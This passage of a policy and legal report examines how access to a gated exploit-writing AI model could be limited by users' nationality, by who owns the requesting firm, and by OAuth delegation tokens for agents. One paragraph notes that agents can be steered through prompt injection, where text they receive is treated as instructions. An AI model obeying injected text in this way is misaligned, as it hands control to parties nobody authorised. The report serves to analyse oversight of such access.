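| Employer incorporated in the United States | Passes | Passes |

The green card doesn't change his skills, his loyalties or the agent he instructs. If it arrives in the second week of the run, he was a foreign person when he gave the first week's instructions but not when he gave the third week's. The provider wouldn't know his status had changed unless the firm reported it.

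If the firm had been one of the trusted partners under the partial approval of June 26, the engineer could have used Mythos 5 despite being on a work visa, because he was the firm's employee. The contractor's staff abroad were not employees of the firm, so the exemption as Mayer Brown describes it would not have covered them.

### Passports and risk

One objection to nationality rules is that a passport is weak evidence of what someone will do with an exploit. The June order excluded a French engineer working for a hospital but not an American criminal who could get past the safeguards. Rozenshtein adds that a ban on foreign staff could remove the researchers a company needs to fix the flaw that worried the government. Over time, American laboratories could also lose the foreign talent they depend on. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according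 to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

The security case for restricting access by nationality is that governments can pressure people and companies. Anthropic's ownership rule reflects this concern about companies, and someone with family in a country like China may face similar pressure. Citizenship is also easier to document than intentions, and a government that thinks a weapon is out of control may want a rule it can apply immediately. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence would use the models.

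This supports a rule about particular countries, or about people with particular ties, much better than a rule about everyone who isn't American. The deemed-export system already makes such distinctions, based on the country a person is treated as belonging to. The worldwide ban does prevent a hostile state from getting around it by recruiting a French citizen, but the state could still recruit an American.

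R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* raises another objection, that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments that inspectors can track by serial number. This is more convincing for a model whose weights anyone can download than for a hosted model, which does have a chokepoint because every request goes through the provider's servers. Anthropic needed only a few hours to shut everyone out, but it couldn't distinguish users by nationality there.

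### Discrimination at work

The customer usually knows more about its employees' nationality than the provider does, so employers do much of the work of applying such a rule. US employment law limits how they can do it. Section 1324b of Title 8 of the US Code prohibits all but the smallest employers from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire or fire. It protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. It allows such discrimination where another law, a regulation or a government contract requires it.

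The engineer on a work visa is not in the protected group. If his employer denied him access to the model while the June order applied, he would have little basis for a claim under this statute, which in any case covers hiring and firing, not the assignment of tools. With a green card, he is in the protected group. A firm that hired only US passport holders for the agent team as a precaution would be rejecting permanent residents whom the export rule allows. It could not rely on the exception, because no law required it to reject them.

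A separate statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, prohibits discrimination based on national origin and does cover conditions of work. A manager who takes the agent away from everyone born in China, including those who are now American citizens, would risk a Title VII claim.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gives employers limited help with finding out their staff's citizenship. In its FAQs, an employer says it believes equal-employment rules forbid asking. The Bureau replies that the information normally comes from a CV or a background check, and that export rules do not regulate hiring. A company may therefore hire a foreign engineer who has permission to work and still need a licence before showing him controlled technology.

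That approach is manageable for a laboratory, because a manager can check each person's status before letting them in. With a shared agent, the firm would have to know the status of everyone who can instruct the agent or open its logs, and update its records whenever someone joined the team or received a green card.

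## Ownership and control of the requesting organisation

A firm can check the passport of everyone who works with its agent and still overlook the people who could put pressure on the firm. Shareholders may never use the agent, and the deemed-export rule treats the Delaware firm as American whoever owns it. Banks, sanctions authorities and Anthropic therefore apply separate rules about owners. Some rules only require a company to name its owners, while others exclude the company because of who owns it. The rules also count shares differently, and in the running case the counting method can decide whether the firm keeps its access.

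### Legal owners, beneficial owners and control

The legal owner of a share is the person or company named in the register of shareholders. The Singapore holding company is the legal owner of 40% of the firm, but the firm's register doesn't show who owns the holding company.

Rules against money laundering go further and require identifying the beneficial owner. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets international standards in this field, uses the term for the human beings who ultimately own or control a customer, or on whose behalf someone carries out a transaction. Thomson Reuters' rulebook entry *Beneficial owner* uses almost the same wording and limits the term to natural persons. The company from the barred country therefore can't be a beneficial owner of the firm, and an investigator has to continue up the chain of ownership and control until they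 reach people, of whom there may be several.

Control is the power to decide what a company does. It usually comes with shares, because shareholders elect the directors, but it doesn't have to. Founders who own only 45% of the shares might have an agreement with the other shareholders that lets them appoint most of the board. A lender might be able to veto any new contract without owning any shares. The FATF definition covers people who exercise "ultimate effective control", so someone can be a beneficial owner under it without owning shares.

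### The 25% rule for banks

The US rule for banks is in eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, part of the online edition of federal regulations. A bank must identify the following people behind a company that becomes its customer:

- Each individual who owns 25% or more of the company, directly or indirectly. There can be at most four.
- One individual with significant responsibility for controlling, managing or directing the company, such as its chief executive. The company must name someone even if nobody owns 25%.

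FinCEN expected the information to stop criminals from hiding behind companies, help with tax compliance and make sanctions harder to evade. Once a bank has identified a company's owners, whoever they are, the rule lets it accept the company unless another law prevents it.

When ownership runs through other companies, FinCEN multiplies the stakes along each chain and adds up the results. In an example from FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), an investor named Betty owns 20% of the customer through one company and 16⅔% through another. Her total is 36⅔%, so the bank must identify her. The bank doesn't have to identify two other investors, who own only 16⅔% each.

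In the running case, the company from the barred country owns 60% of the holding company, which owns 40% of the firm. That gives it 24% of the firm indirectly, and its direct stake of 15% brings the total to 39%. But the bank has to identify people, not companies. It must identify the founder with 30%, but not the founder with 15% unless the firm names that founder as the person in control. If one person owned all of the company from the barred country, they would hold 39% of the firm and the bank would have to identify them, but it wouldn't have to identify someone who owned half of that company and so held 19.5% of the firm. The cut-off is a stake of about 64% in that company. If thousands of small investors own it, the bank may not get the name of anyone from the barred country.

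FinCEN does not require a bank to investigate a customer's ownership structure independently. The bank may accept what the customer tells it unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on that information. Since February 2026, a bank has not had to identify the owners again when an existing customer opens another account. It does not have to ask again during a routine review either. An AI provider that copied these rules could go years without learning that a customer had a new majority owner.

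### The 50% rules for sanctions and exports

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs sanctions, keeps a list of people and companies whose property Americans must freeze. Americans may not deal with these "blocked" persons without permission. Under OFAC's 50% rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if it is not on the list. OFAC adds their stakes together, so two blocked investors with 25% each are enough. The rule stops a blocked person from trading through an unlisted subsidiary, without OFAC having to find and list every one.

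In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the same approach for the Entity List of restricted foreign organisations, through what it called the Affiliates Rule. Until then, a listed company's restrictions applied to its branch offices but not to its legally distinct subsidiaries, unless BIS listed them separately. BIS was concerned that listed companies could keep creating subsidiaries to evade the restrictions.

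In a worked example in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, Companies A and B are both on the Entity List. A owns 35% of Company C and B owns 15%, which makes 50%, so the restrictions extend to C. C owns 50% of Company D, so the restrictions extend to D as well. BIS treats C as if it were on the list itself and counts its stake in D in full. If BIS multiplied the stakes as FinCEN does, A and B would own only 25% of D.

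The Affiliates Rule is also much stricter than the bank rule about what a company has to find out. An exporter has a duty to determine who owns the foreign companies it deals with, and BIS can penalise it for a mistake even if it acted in good faith. If an exporter knows that a listed company holds some of the shares, it must find out how many before it goes ahead, or else it needs a licence or an exception.

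The rule is not currently in force. BIS suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal with China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). Shortly before the year was up, BIS extended the suspension until January 10, 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026), a decision that DIGITIMES also links to trade relations (*US-China trade truce gains breathing room*, 2026). For now, BIS has returned to the older standard, under which a separately incorporated subsidiary is free of its parent's restrictions unless BIS has listed it too. Because the suspension was a concession in trade negotiations, it is poor evidence that BIS changed its mind about the risk of evasion.

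### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's rule of September 2025 covers any company whose ownership subjects it to control from a place that Anthropic doesn't serve, even if the company is not on any government list. Anthropic worries that a government could compel such a company to share data, and that the company could use Claude's answers to train competing models.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, the ban also covers customers who reach Claude through a cloud service. The ban is estimated to cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and an Anthropic executive acknowledged that some of this business would probably go to competitors. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports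 that Anthropic has described itself as the only leading AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled firms and their foreign subsidiaries. If that is still true, the firm in the running case could fail one provider's ownership rule and find that another provider has none.

### Does the barred company own 55% or 39%?

If the holding company's stake counts in full, the company from the barred country has 40% plus its direct 15%, or 55% of the firm. If the stakes are multiplied, it has 39%. The rules treat the firm as follows:

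| Rule | Counting method | Result for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 25% rule for banks | Multiplication: 39% | It can have an account but must name any individual with 25% or more and one person in control |
| OFAC's 50% rule | Full counting: 55% | It is blocked if the company from the barred country is blocked |
| Affiliates Rule, if it were in force | Full counting: 55% | It is unaffected, because the rule extends only to foreign companies |
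| Anthropic's rule | Not published | It is barred at 55%; at 39%, the decision depends on whether Anthropic finds control in another way |

The two government rules matter only if the parent is on OFAC's list or the Entity List, and coming from a barred country does not by itself put a company on either. If the parent were on the Entity List and the Affiliates Rule were in force, the rule would cover the Singapore holding company but not the Delaware firm. The Delaware firm would then need a licence to send controlled technology to its largest shareholder.

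Multiplication measures who gets the money, while full counting is closer to measuring voting power. If the firm paid out $1 million in dividends and the holding company passed its share on, the barred company would receive $390,000. But because the barred company owns 60% of the holding company, it can normally decide how the holding company votes, and together they can outvote the founders by 55 to 45.

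Under full counting, though, a company's share can drop suddenly when its ownership falls below the threshold. Suppose the barred company owned 49% of the holding company instead of 60%. Its share of the firm would fall from 39% to 34.6% by multiplication, but from 55% to 15% by full counting, because the holding company's stake would no longer be counted as the barred company's.

Full counting is sometimes less strict than multiplication. Suppose the barred company holds 30% of another firm directly and owns 45% of a holding company that has the other 70%. Multiplication gives the barred company 61.5% of the firm, a majority, while full counting gives it 30%.

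Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify which calculation to use. Its threshold of more than 50% applies to stakes that companies from unsupported regions hold "directly or indirectly", which is compatible with either. Anthropic bars companies whose ownership structures subject them to control from an unsupported region, and says that this "includes" majority-owned ones. The percentage therefore seems to be one example of control, and a company below it could still be ineligible. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) summarised the rule more narrowly, as a ban on majority-owned companies.

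The firm in the running case is probably ineligible. Anthropic is concerned that an owner could force a company to cooperate, and an owner that can outvote the founders is well placed to do that. The founders' best counterargument would be to point to an agreement that gives them most of the board seats. Anthropic doesn't say whether it would accept such an agreement.

The contract does little to resolve this uncertainty for the firm. Courts often interpret an unclear term against whoever wrote it, but under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* neither side counts as the author. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking its policy on supported regions. The customer can take the dispute to arbitration, but only after trying to settle it informally for 45 days, which is more than twice as long as the agent's run.

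Anthropic's wording also differs from the government rules at exactly 50%. If the barred company sold five percentage points of its direct stake, full counting would give it 50% of the firm. OFAC's rule would still apply, because it covers stakes of 50% or more, but Anthropic's clause, which requires a majority, would not. The clause also counts only companies as owners, so if someone living in the barred country owned the whole firm personally, Anthropic would have to rely on its general wording about control.

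Regulators can avoid ownership percentages by asking where the company at the top of the chain has its headquarters. BIS did this in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, which requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS (2026) wanted to prevent companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries. The rule covers chips, not access to models, but a provider could use the same test. The provider would still have to define "ultimate parent", and for a firm with divided ownership like this one, it would have to decide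 what counts as control.

### Owners on paper

A percentage rule also depends on the share register showing who actually controls the firm. Suppose that a week before the firm applies for access, the company from the barred country sells six percentage points of its direct stake to its chairman's cousin for a token price. Full counting now gives the company 49%, and the firm passes.

OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) covers sales like this. In one of its examples, a sanctioned oligarch transferred a private jet to a trust for his wife and kept flying in it. OFAC regards the jet as still partly his, because it considers who has a practical and economic interest in the property as well as whose name is on the papers. Warning signs include an unreasonable price, a transfer to a relative, suspicious timing and vague answers about the old owner's role. Another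 is that the old owner remains involved in using or managing the property, perhaps through a proxy. No single sign is decisive, and the guidance does not have the force of law.

In June 2025, OFAC fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, about $216 million, partly for failing to comply with a subpoena. GVA had managed an investment for a sanctioned Russian oligarch and had dealt with his nephew, whom it knew to be his proxy. IPI Partners, a Chicago private equity firm, later settled a similar case with OFAC, which found that IPI had reason to know that the sanctioned investor ultimately made the relevant investment decisions.

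OFAC treated a US trust as blocked because a sanctioned person could direct it, although that person did not own 50% of it. The law firm Davis Polk sees a tension between this approach and the 50% rule. A company that only added up ownership percentages would have wrongly concluded that the trust was not blocked.

The objection has some force, because anyone with an accurate list of shareholders can apply the 50% rule, whereas a company can't be certain in advance how OFAC will weigh half a dozen warning signs. But the 50% rule alone would reward the sale to the cousin. BIS combined the two approaches in the Affiliates Rule, which set a fixed threshold of 50% and, below that, treated a large minority stake or shared directors as a reason to investigate further. An AI provider could do the same when a firm applies, although it would have fewer ways to find out the truth. OFAC can issue a subpoena,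 while Anthropic can make reasonable requests for information and suspend a customer that refuses to cooperate.

### Controlling a company and controlling its agent

The provider could have a perfect list of owners and still not know who instructs the firm's agent. On the sixteenth night, the company from the barred country may control 55% of the votes but have no login, no knowledge of the job and no copy of the results. The instruction that led to the request for an exploit came from the French engineer, who owns no shares.

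Now suppose the two founders bought out everyone else and owned the whole firm. It would pass every ownership test. A company from the barred country could still direct the agent in several ways:

- Through a contract. The company is a client of the firm, and the contract lets it set the agent's targets each morning.
- Through credentials. The company kept an administrator's login from its days as a shareholder and can still change the agent's instructions.
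- Through supply. The firm rents the agent ready-made from the company, which can alter its behaviour with an overnight update.

In each case the company might obtain the exploit without owning any shares. Anthropic's ownership rule doesn't fit these cases well, because it describes control that comes from an ownership structure. Other terms might cover them, such as Anthropic's ban on helping people in unsupported regions use Claude.

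The rules for companies do not define control of an agent, but they suggest a definition by analogy. A person or company would control an agent if they could in practice decide what it does or who receives its results, whether or not they had ever used that power. This is an extrapolation from the control part of the bank rule and from OFAC's attention to who uses and manages property. In the running case, the relevant powers are divided:

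| Power over the agent | Rough equivalent in a company | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving it goals and instructions | Directing the staff | The team lead and the engineer |
| Changing its model, tools or standing instructions | Replacing the management | The firm's administrators and, for some settings, the coding platform |
| Choosing which credentials it can use | Deciding who may sign for the bank account | The firm's administrators |
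| Receiving or redirecting its results | Receiving the profits | The firm, which passes a report to the hospital |

The power to stop an agent should probably not count as control of it, just as a bank doesn't control a company merely because it can freeze the company's account. The provider can stop any agent from using its model by withdrawing the credential, and the platform can switch off the server. If that amounted to control, the provider would control all its customers' agents.

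Control of an agent can't be measured in percentages as ownership of a company can. The engineer gave the agent about half of its instructions, but one instruction to test the login server may matter more than a hundred corrections to the report's layout. A more useful test is whether someone could make the agent send a request to the gated model, or obtain the answer, without any eligible person's agreement. By this test, the engineer has control if he can instruct the agent without the team lead's approval. OFAC's practice of adding stakes together is still useful. If the agent needed two approvals for each exploit, two people working for the same barred company could control it together, although neither could do so alone.

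Under this test, the company from the barred country does not directly control the agent, even with 55% of the votes. It would first have to replace the directors, who would then have to give orders to the staff. That is slow, and the founders would notice. But it is close to Anthropic's fear that a government could make an owner use its power over a company. A test for control of the agent would miss this risk on its own, so it would have to supplement the ownership rule.

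The contractor's agent is a harder case. What it found in the hospital's software that afternoon helped to prompt the request. Normally that is influence, not control, much as a supplier's invoice leads a company to make a payment it could have refused. But agents sometimes treat text they receive as an instruction, a weakness that attackers exploit through prompt injection. If the contractor could reliably steer the firm's agent this way, it would have control in practice, although nobody had granted it any.

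A provider could also adapt the two parts of the bank rule. The firm would name one person with overall responsibility for the agent and everyone who meets the test for control of it, as it names large shareholders to a bank. FinCEN expects the person in control of a company to be a high-level official with access to information about its daily operations. For an agent, the chief executive may be too senior, since they may never have seen its instructions, while the team lead knows what the agent is doing and can change its instructions.

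This list would still omit someone who ordered the work but neither owns the firm nor controls the agent. The FATF definition covers that person because it includes anyone on whose behalf a transaction takes place. If the firm had secretly accepted the job from a client in the barred country, the people behind that client would be the closest thing to beneficial owners of the request. The US bank rule has no equivalent provision because it defines beneficial owners by their relationship to the company, not to a particular transaction.

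The provider would also find this harder to check than a shareholding. Companies keep registers of their shareholders but don't have to keep one of the people who can instruct an agent. The provider would depend on a list written by the firm, which could be out of date as soon as an administrator created another login.

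## How well ownership rules have found the real owner

Banks and company registers have relied for years on lists of owners that the companies themselves supply. Researchers have tested some of the firms that are supposed to check this information, and official bodies have reviewed the registers. Most of the results are discouraging for an AI provider thinking of copying the rules.

### Shopping for an anonymous company

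A shell company has no employees or business of its own. Anyone can order one online for between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars from a corporate service provider, a firm that sets up companies for other people. FATF standards require that the authorities be able to trace every company to its real owner, which is very difficult if the provider never checked who the buyer was.

Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested whether sellers make this check. In 2010 and 2011 they posed as consultants and approached almost 3,800 sellers in more than 170 jurisdictions by email, making 7,146 approaches in all. Each email gave common reasons for wanting a company, such as limiting liability and keeping business confidential, and asked which identity documents the seller needed. The researchers randomly varied the customer's nationality and parts of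 the text, so that some customers seemed harmless and others resembled money launderers, corrupt officials or terrorist financiers, according to *Global Shell Games*, an early paper on the experiment.

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, a preliminary conference paper, compared the two rounds:

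| Seller's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the customer | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified photo ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for photo ID without certification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no ID | 8.7% | 10% |

In the first round, 22% of the sellers that replied asked for no identification, and almost half were willing to go ahead without a certified document. The second-round results looked slightly worse, but the researchers used a new list of sellers, so the change may not be real. Still, it is hard to argue that a decade of new ownership laws had improved matters.

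Sellers also responded in much the same way to risky and harmless customers. This is the most reliable finding, because the researchers assigned the customer profiles at random. The percentages are less certain because they come from what sellers wrote in emails, and a seller who didn't mention a passport might still have asked for one before completing the sale.

A buyer needs only one careless seller. If each approach has an 8.7% chance of success, ten approaches give about a 60% chance of finding one, and 25 give about 90%. On average, a buyer would have needed more than 25 approaches in offshore financial centres, but only about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that wrote many of the rules. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) also found that firms in tax havens complied more often, and that they responded when an email mentioned international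 law.

American sellers ignored 78% of approaches, probably because many serve only domestic customers. But 274 of the 660 replies offered to sell a company without asking for any identification. Sellers in Delaware, where the firm in the running case is incorporated, were among the least strict about identification.

### Banks and risky customers

In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) tested banks, which are supervised more strictly than company sellers. They set up real shell companies and used them to request accounts at all the world's internationally connected banks. Some of the companies suggested corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others were innocuous. This made little or no difference to how often the banks offered their services or properly identified the owners.

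ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), an article from a network of investigative journalists, described the industry as turning a blind eye. The banks were just as indifferent to how much money the customer offered, and Findley and colleagues think habit may explain this better than greed does, with staff following a standard procedure whoever is asking. If so, an AI provider with honest intentions could make the same mistake by sending every applicant through the same form.

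### Laws and enforcement

Findley and colleagues also compared the strength of countries' 2010 laws against financial secrecy with the behaviour of their company sellers. Stricter laws went with better behaviour, but they accounted for only about 17% of the variation between countries. The most important outlier was the United States, whose sellers behaved much worse than expected from its laws.

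FATF's own assessments show a similar gap. In a 2022 FATF review, reported by the trade publisher FST Media, 52% of the assessed jurisdictions had adequate laws on ownership transparency. Only 10% had effective supervision, although that figure covers money-laundering rules in general. In 2019, David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, said that the preventive measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate" because they so often became a box-ticking exercise.

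More recent assessments show the problem persists in individual countries. In June 2026, FATF (2026) told Bolivia, which is on its "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring, to make sure it punishes breaches of its ownership rules.

### The UK register

Another approach is to put every company's owners in a central register. The UK's register, which anyone can search, lists owners as "persons with significant control". For years, Companies House, which runs it, did not ask for proof. Findley and colleagues found entries for a Mr XXXXXX and for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

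A 2023 law gave Companies House powers to clean up the register. By March 2026 the agency had removed 151,000 registered office addresses and 95,200 addresses of controlling owners, according to its *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026). These numbers come from enforcement work, not a random sample, so they don't measure what share of the register was false.

Since November 18, 2025, new directors and controlling owners have had to verify their identity. Existing ones had a year to do so. Geary's *Millions of directors still unverified* (2026) reports that by the end of June 2026, 55% of directors but only 42% of controlling owners had reported a verified identity. The register is meant to reveal controlling owners, yet they complied more slowly than directors. Some of the delay may be innocent. *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance*, from the accountants'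 professional body ICAEW, explains that someone who is both a director and an owner has to enter a code for each role, which is easy to overlook.

The identity check should remove Mr XXXXXX, but it confirms only that the named person exists. The chairman's cousin from the sham sale in the previous section could pass by showing his own passport. About a fifth of the people verified by March had gone through outside firms instead of Companies House, and some such firms have a poor record. The High Court recently shut down three connected companies that had supported the registration of more than 11,000 UK companies, mostly for clients in China, without any money-laundering checks. Outside firms must now have a UK supervisor before they can verify anyone, and Companies House had suspended or removed 130 of them by the end of March.

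### Public access in the European Union

The EU used to require its member states to open their ownership registers to the public. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement in a case about Luxembourg's register, because public access interfered too seriously with owners' privacy and the protection of their personal data. In 2024 the EU limited public access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists and campaigners working on financial crime. An AI provider worried about foreign control rather than money laundering would have to argue that it qualifies.

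Public access lets outsiders find mistakes, as they did with the absurd entries in the UK. But owners can reasonably object that a public list of who owns what can also help blackmailers. The court's ruling left the authorities' access intact, although they don't always have it in practice. Moneylaundering.com's *Beneficial Ownership Gaps Mar Italy's Otherwise Solid FATF Scorecard* (2026) reports that FATF criticised Italy for blocking even law enforcement from its register.

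### The American register

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to create a US ownership register open to the authorities but not to the public. Companies had to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, with the same 25% threshold as the bank rule. FinCEN expected about 32.6 million companies to report.

In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. About 20,000 foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report. GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the exemption covered more than 99% of the companies that previously had to report.

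FinCEN made the exemption permanent in a rule that took effect on August 14, 2026. It also promised to delete the information Americans had already reported (U.S. Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27 to overturn the rule and stop the deletion (Sidley, *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, 2026). The exemption still applies, and it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting data. The Act remains in force, and the Supreme Court has declined to hear two challenges to it.

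Treasury argues that most of the exempted companies are small and legitimate, and that the reports weren't useful enough to justify the burden. It adds that banks still have to identify their customers' owners. GAO replies that some transactions don't go through banks and that Treasury's 2025 rule gave no analysis to support its view of the reports' usefulness. The American Bankers Association says banks can't carry the burden alone (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The reversal shows that an ownership register can be politically fragile, but it isn't evidence that the register would have failed to find real owners.

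The exemption makes the firm in the running case harder to investigate. A company from the barred country may control 55% of its votes, but the firm doesn't have to report this to FinCEN because it was formed in Delaware. The Singapore holding company would have to report only if it had registered to do business in a US state. Delaware requires a corporation to name a director or officer, who might not own any shares. As GAO notes, the United States generally doesn't restrict foreign ownership of companies formed there, so an American company may well have foreign owners.

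### Checking what a customer declares

There is strong evidence that declarations of ownership are unreliable when nobody checks them. The UK accepted obviously made-up declarations for years, and many firms that sell companies were willing to do so without seeing the buyer's passport. The evidence doesn't show how many ordinary companies lie about their owners. Most probably don't, but ownership rules are aimed at the few that have something to hide.

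An AI provider is less able than a bank to check what a firm declares about its owners. The firm's bank would see a dividend go to Singapore, while the provider sees only the payment of its own invoices. US law also requires banks to report suspicious transactions and protects them when they share certain suspicions with each other. AI providers have no equivalent general duty or protection. If OpenAI rejected a firm for lying about its owners, the firm could apply to Anthropic, which might never hear about the lie.

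Unlike the bank, the provider can read the agent's requests. If the firm claimed to work only for American hospitals but its agent kept writing reports for a client in the barred country, the provider could notice. The bank would see only a payment, perhaps from an innocent-looking intermediary. But requests don't show who owns the company, only who is directing the work. In the running case, the majority owner never contacts the agent, so the provider could not identify that owner even if it read three weeks of requests perfectly.

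### Differences between gatekeepers

Company sellers differed widely even under the same laws. Comparing laws with behaviour gives only moderate evidence that the gatekeeper matters more than the law, because countries differ in many other ways. Offshore sellers, for example, may have more practice with foreign customers. But the finding that gatekeepers ignored risk is hard to explain away, because customers were assigned at random.

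AI providers have an advantage here because there are few of them. Someone who wants an anonymous company can try thousands of sellers, but only a handful of providers offer a leading model for writing exploits. A provider can also apply one procedure to every customer and correct it for all of them at once. But a weakness in that procedure would also affect every customer, and a weakness at Persona would affect both OpenAI and Anthropic.

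Banks are under more outside pressure than providers, because a bank that skips a check can be fined, while a provider that skips one has often broken only its own policy. The better results offshore, where FATF and large countries had pressed for reform, suggest that such pressure helps. A provider could create some pressure itself by repeating the shell-company experiment on its own reviewers. It could hire testers to apply with randomly assigned owners, some harmless and some suspicious, and see whether the reviewers treated them differently.

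### Stakes just below a threshold

Thresholds plausibly encourage people to hold slightly less than the limit, but the evidence for this is weaker. Five partners can easily avoid the ownership part of the American 25% rule by holding 20% each. OFAC's cases show that some sanctioned owners do rearrange their property. But the experiments didn't test the effect of a threshold, because a seller who doesn't ask for a passport doesn't ask about ownership percentages either. Someone could test it by checking whether unusually many shareholders hold just under 25%, and whether their holdings change when the threshold does.

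Some jurisdictions set lower thresholds. Alaska requires corporations to name anyone with at least 5% of the shares, according to GAO, and Washington, D.C., sets its threshold at 10%. A lower threshold makes evasion harder because an owner who wants to hide needs more people to hold shares for them, but it also means more paperwork for honest companies.

An AI provider has more freedom than a bank because it writes its own conditions. Under Anthropic's broad wording on control, a customer trying to evade the rule can't be sure that 49% ownership is safe, but honest customers can't be sure either. The provider is also less able than a sanctions authority to find out whether several small shareholders are working together.

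### Out-of-date records

The UK's new identity checks also suggest that ownership records go out of date. In the fortnight after the checks became compulsory, Companies House accepted 18,200 changes to controlling owners, 96% more than in the same period a year earlier. Companies House thinks the new rule prompted people to review their details. Some owners may instead have rearranged their companies to avoid the check, so the increase is moderate evidence of old errors and doesn't show how long the records had been wrong.

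The American bank rule has done less to prevent this since FinCEN relaxed it in February 2026. An AI provider could do better because its customers use its service constantly and it can suspend them within hours. It could require the firm to reconfirm its owners every month and before any run longer than a week. If the founders sold their shares on the tenth day of the agent's run, the firm would have to disclose the sale or make a false statement at its next confirmation.

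Asking about ownership more often wouldn't necessarily help. The firm's agent may renew its access token every hour, and if the provider asked each time, the firm would soon write a program to answer yes.

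## How authority passes to an agent and how it ends

When the firm's agent calls the gated model at night, the provider can learn about the people behind it only from what the firm declared earlier and what the agent's credential contains. Declarations go out of date, as the company registers have shown, so it matters how much information a credential can hold. There are standard ways to identify a person and an agent and list permissions in one token. They work well inside a single company, but much less well across several companies and several weeks.

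### Impersonation and delegation

The quickest way to give an agent access is to give it your own. If the team lead copies her login token into the agent's settings, the agent can do whatever she can do, and the provider can't distinguish its requests from hers. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the internet standard for swapping one token for another, calls this impersonation. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the provider can see that it is acting for her.

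People now commonly hand their own credentials to agents, according to *Back to the Future*, a post by NIST, the US standards agency. Services therefore often log an agent's call as if the user had made it, as South (2025) describes in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. After an accident at the hospital, nobody could tell from such a log whether the team lead had typed the request for the exploit or was asleep when the agent sent it.

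Delegation distinguishes the team lead from the agent but not from the engineer. OAuth assumes that a program acts for one person, and South found no popular protocol for an agent that a team shares. In his example, a finance chief's agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent has access to salaries because she does, so it may reveal them to everyone in the chat. A safer rule would limit the agent to what everyone in the group may see. Under a nationality condition, that rule would make the firm's agent lose access to the gated model as soon as the French engineer joined the team.

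### Exchanging one token for another

To delegate with OAuth, the firm needs an authorization server, a program that issues tokens under rules the firm sets. The exchange works as follows:

1. The agent sends the server two tokens, one representing the team lead (the subject) and one representing itself (the actor). It can also specify where it wants to use the new token and for what.
2. The server checks both tokens against the firm's rules. The team lead's token may include a field that names who is allowed to act for her.
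3. The server issues a new token that names both of them. It can give this token fewer permissions than the team lead has.
4. The agent attaches the new token to its request, and the provider checks it.

If the agent sends only the team lead's token in the first step, the result is impersonation. In simplified form, the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss":   "firm-login-server",
  "aud":   "gated-model-provider",
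  "sub":   "team-lead",
  "act":   { "sub": "firm-agent" },
  "scope": "find-flaws write-exploits",
  "exp":   1796439600
}
```

The first two fields name the server that issued the token and the service that should accept it. The "sub" field holds the subject, "act" the actor and "scope" the permissions. The last field is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, which here is 3 a.m. UTC on December 5, 2026.

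The engineer does not appear. The firm could include him by having the team lead delegate to him and having him delegate to the agent. The standard records earlier actors by nesting them inside the current one:

```
"sub": "team-lead",
"act": {
  "sub": "firm-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "engineer" }
}
```

The provider can now read the engineer's name, but the standard doesn't allow it to use the name to decide on access. Jones and colleagues let a service consider only the token's main fields and the current actor, and they call earlier actors "informational only". To check the engineer's nationality when deciding on access, the provider would have to agree with the firm on a separate main field for the person giving the instructions.

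### A grant that the person signs

In a token exchange, the firm's server issues the new token, and the team lead may never see it. South and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the person should sign the grant herself. Their design uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token comes from an ordinary login service and describes the person.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities, its limits and its links to other AI systems.
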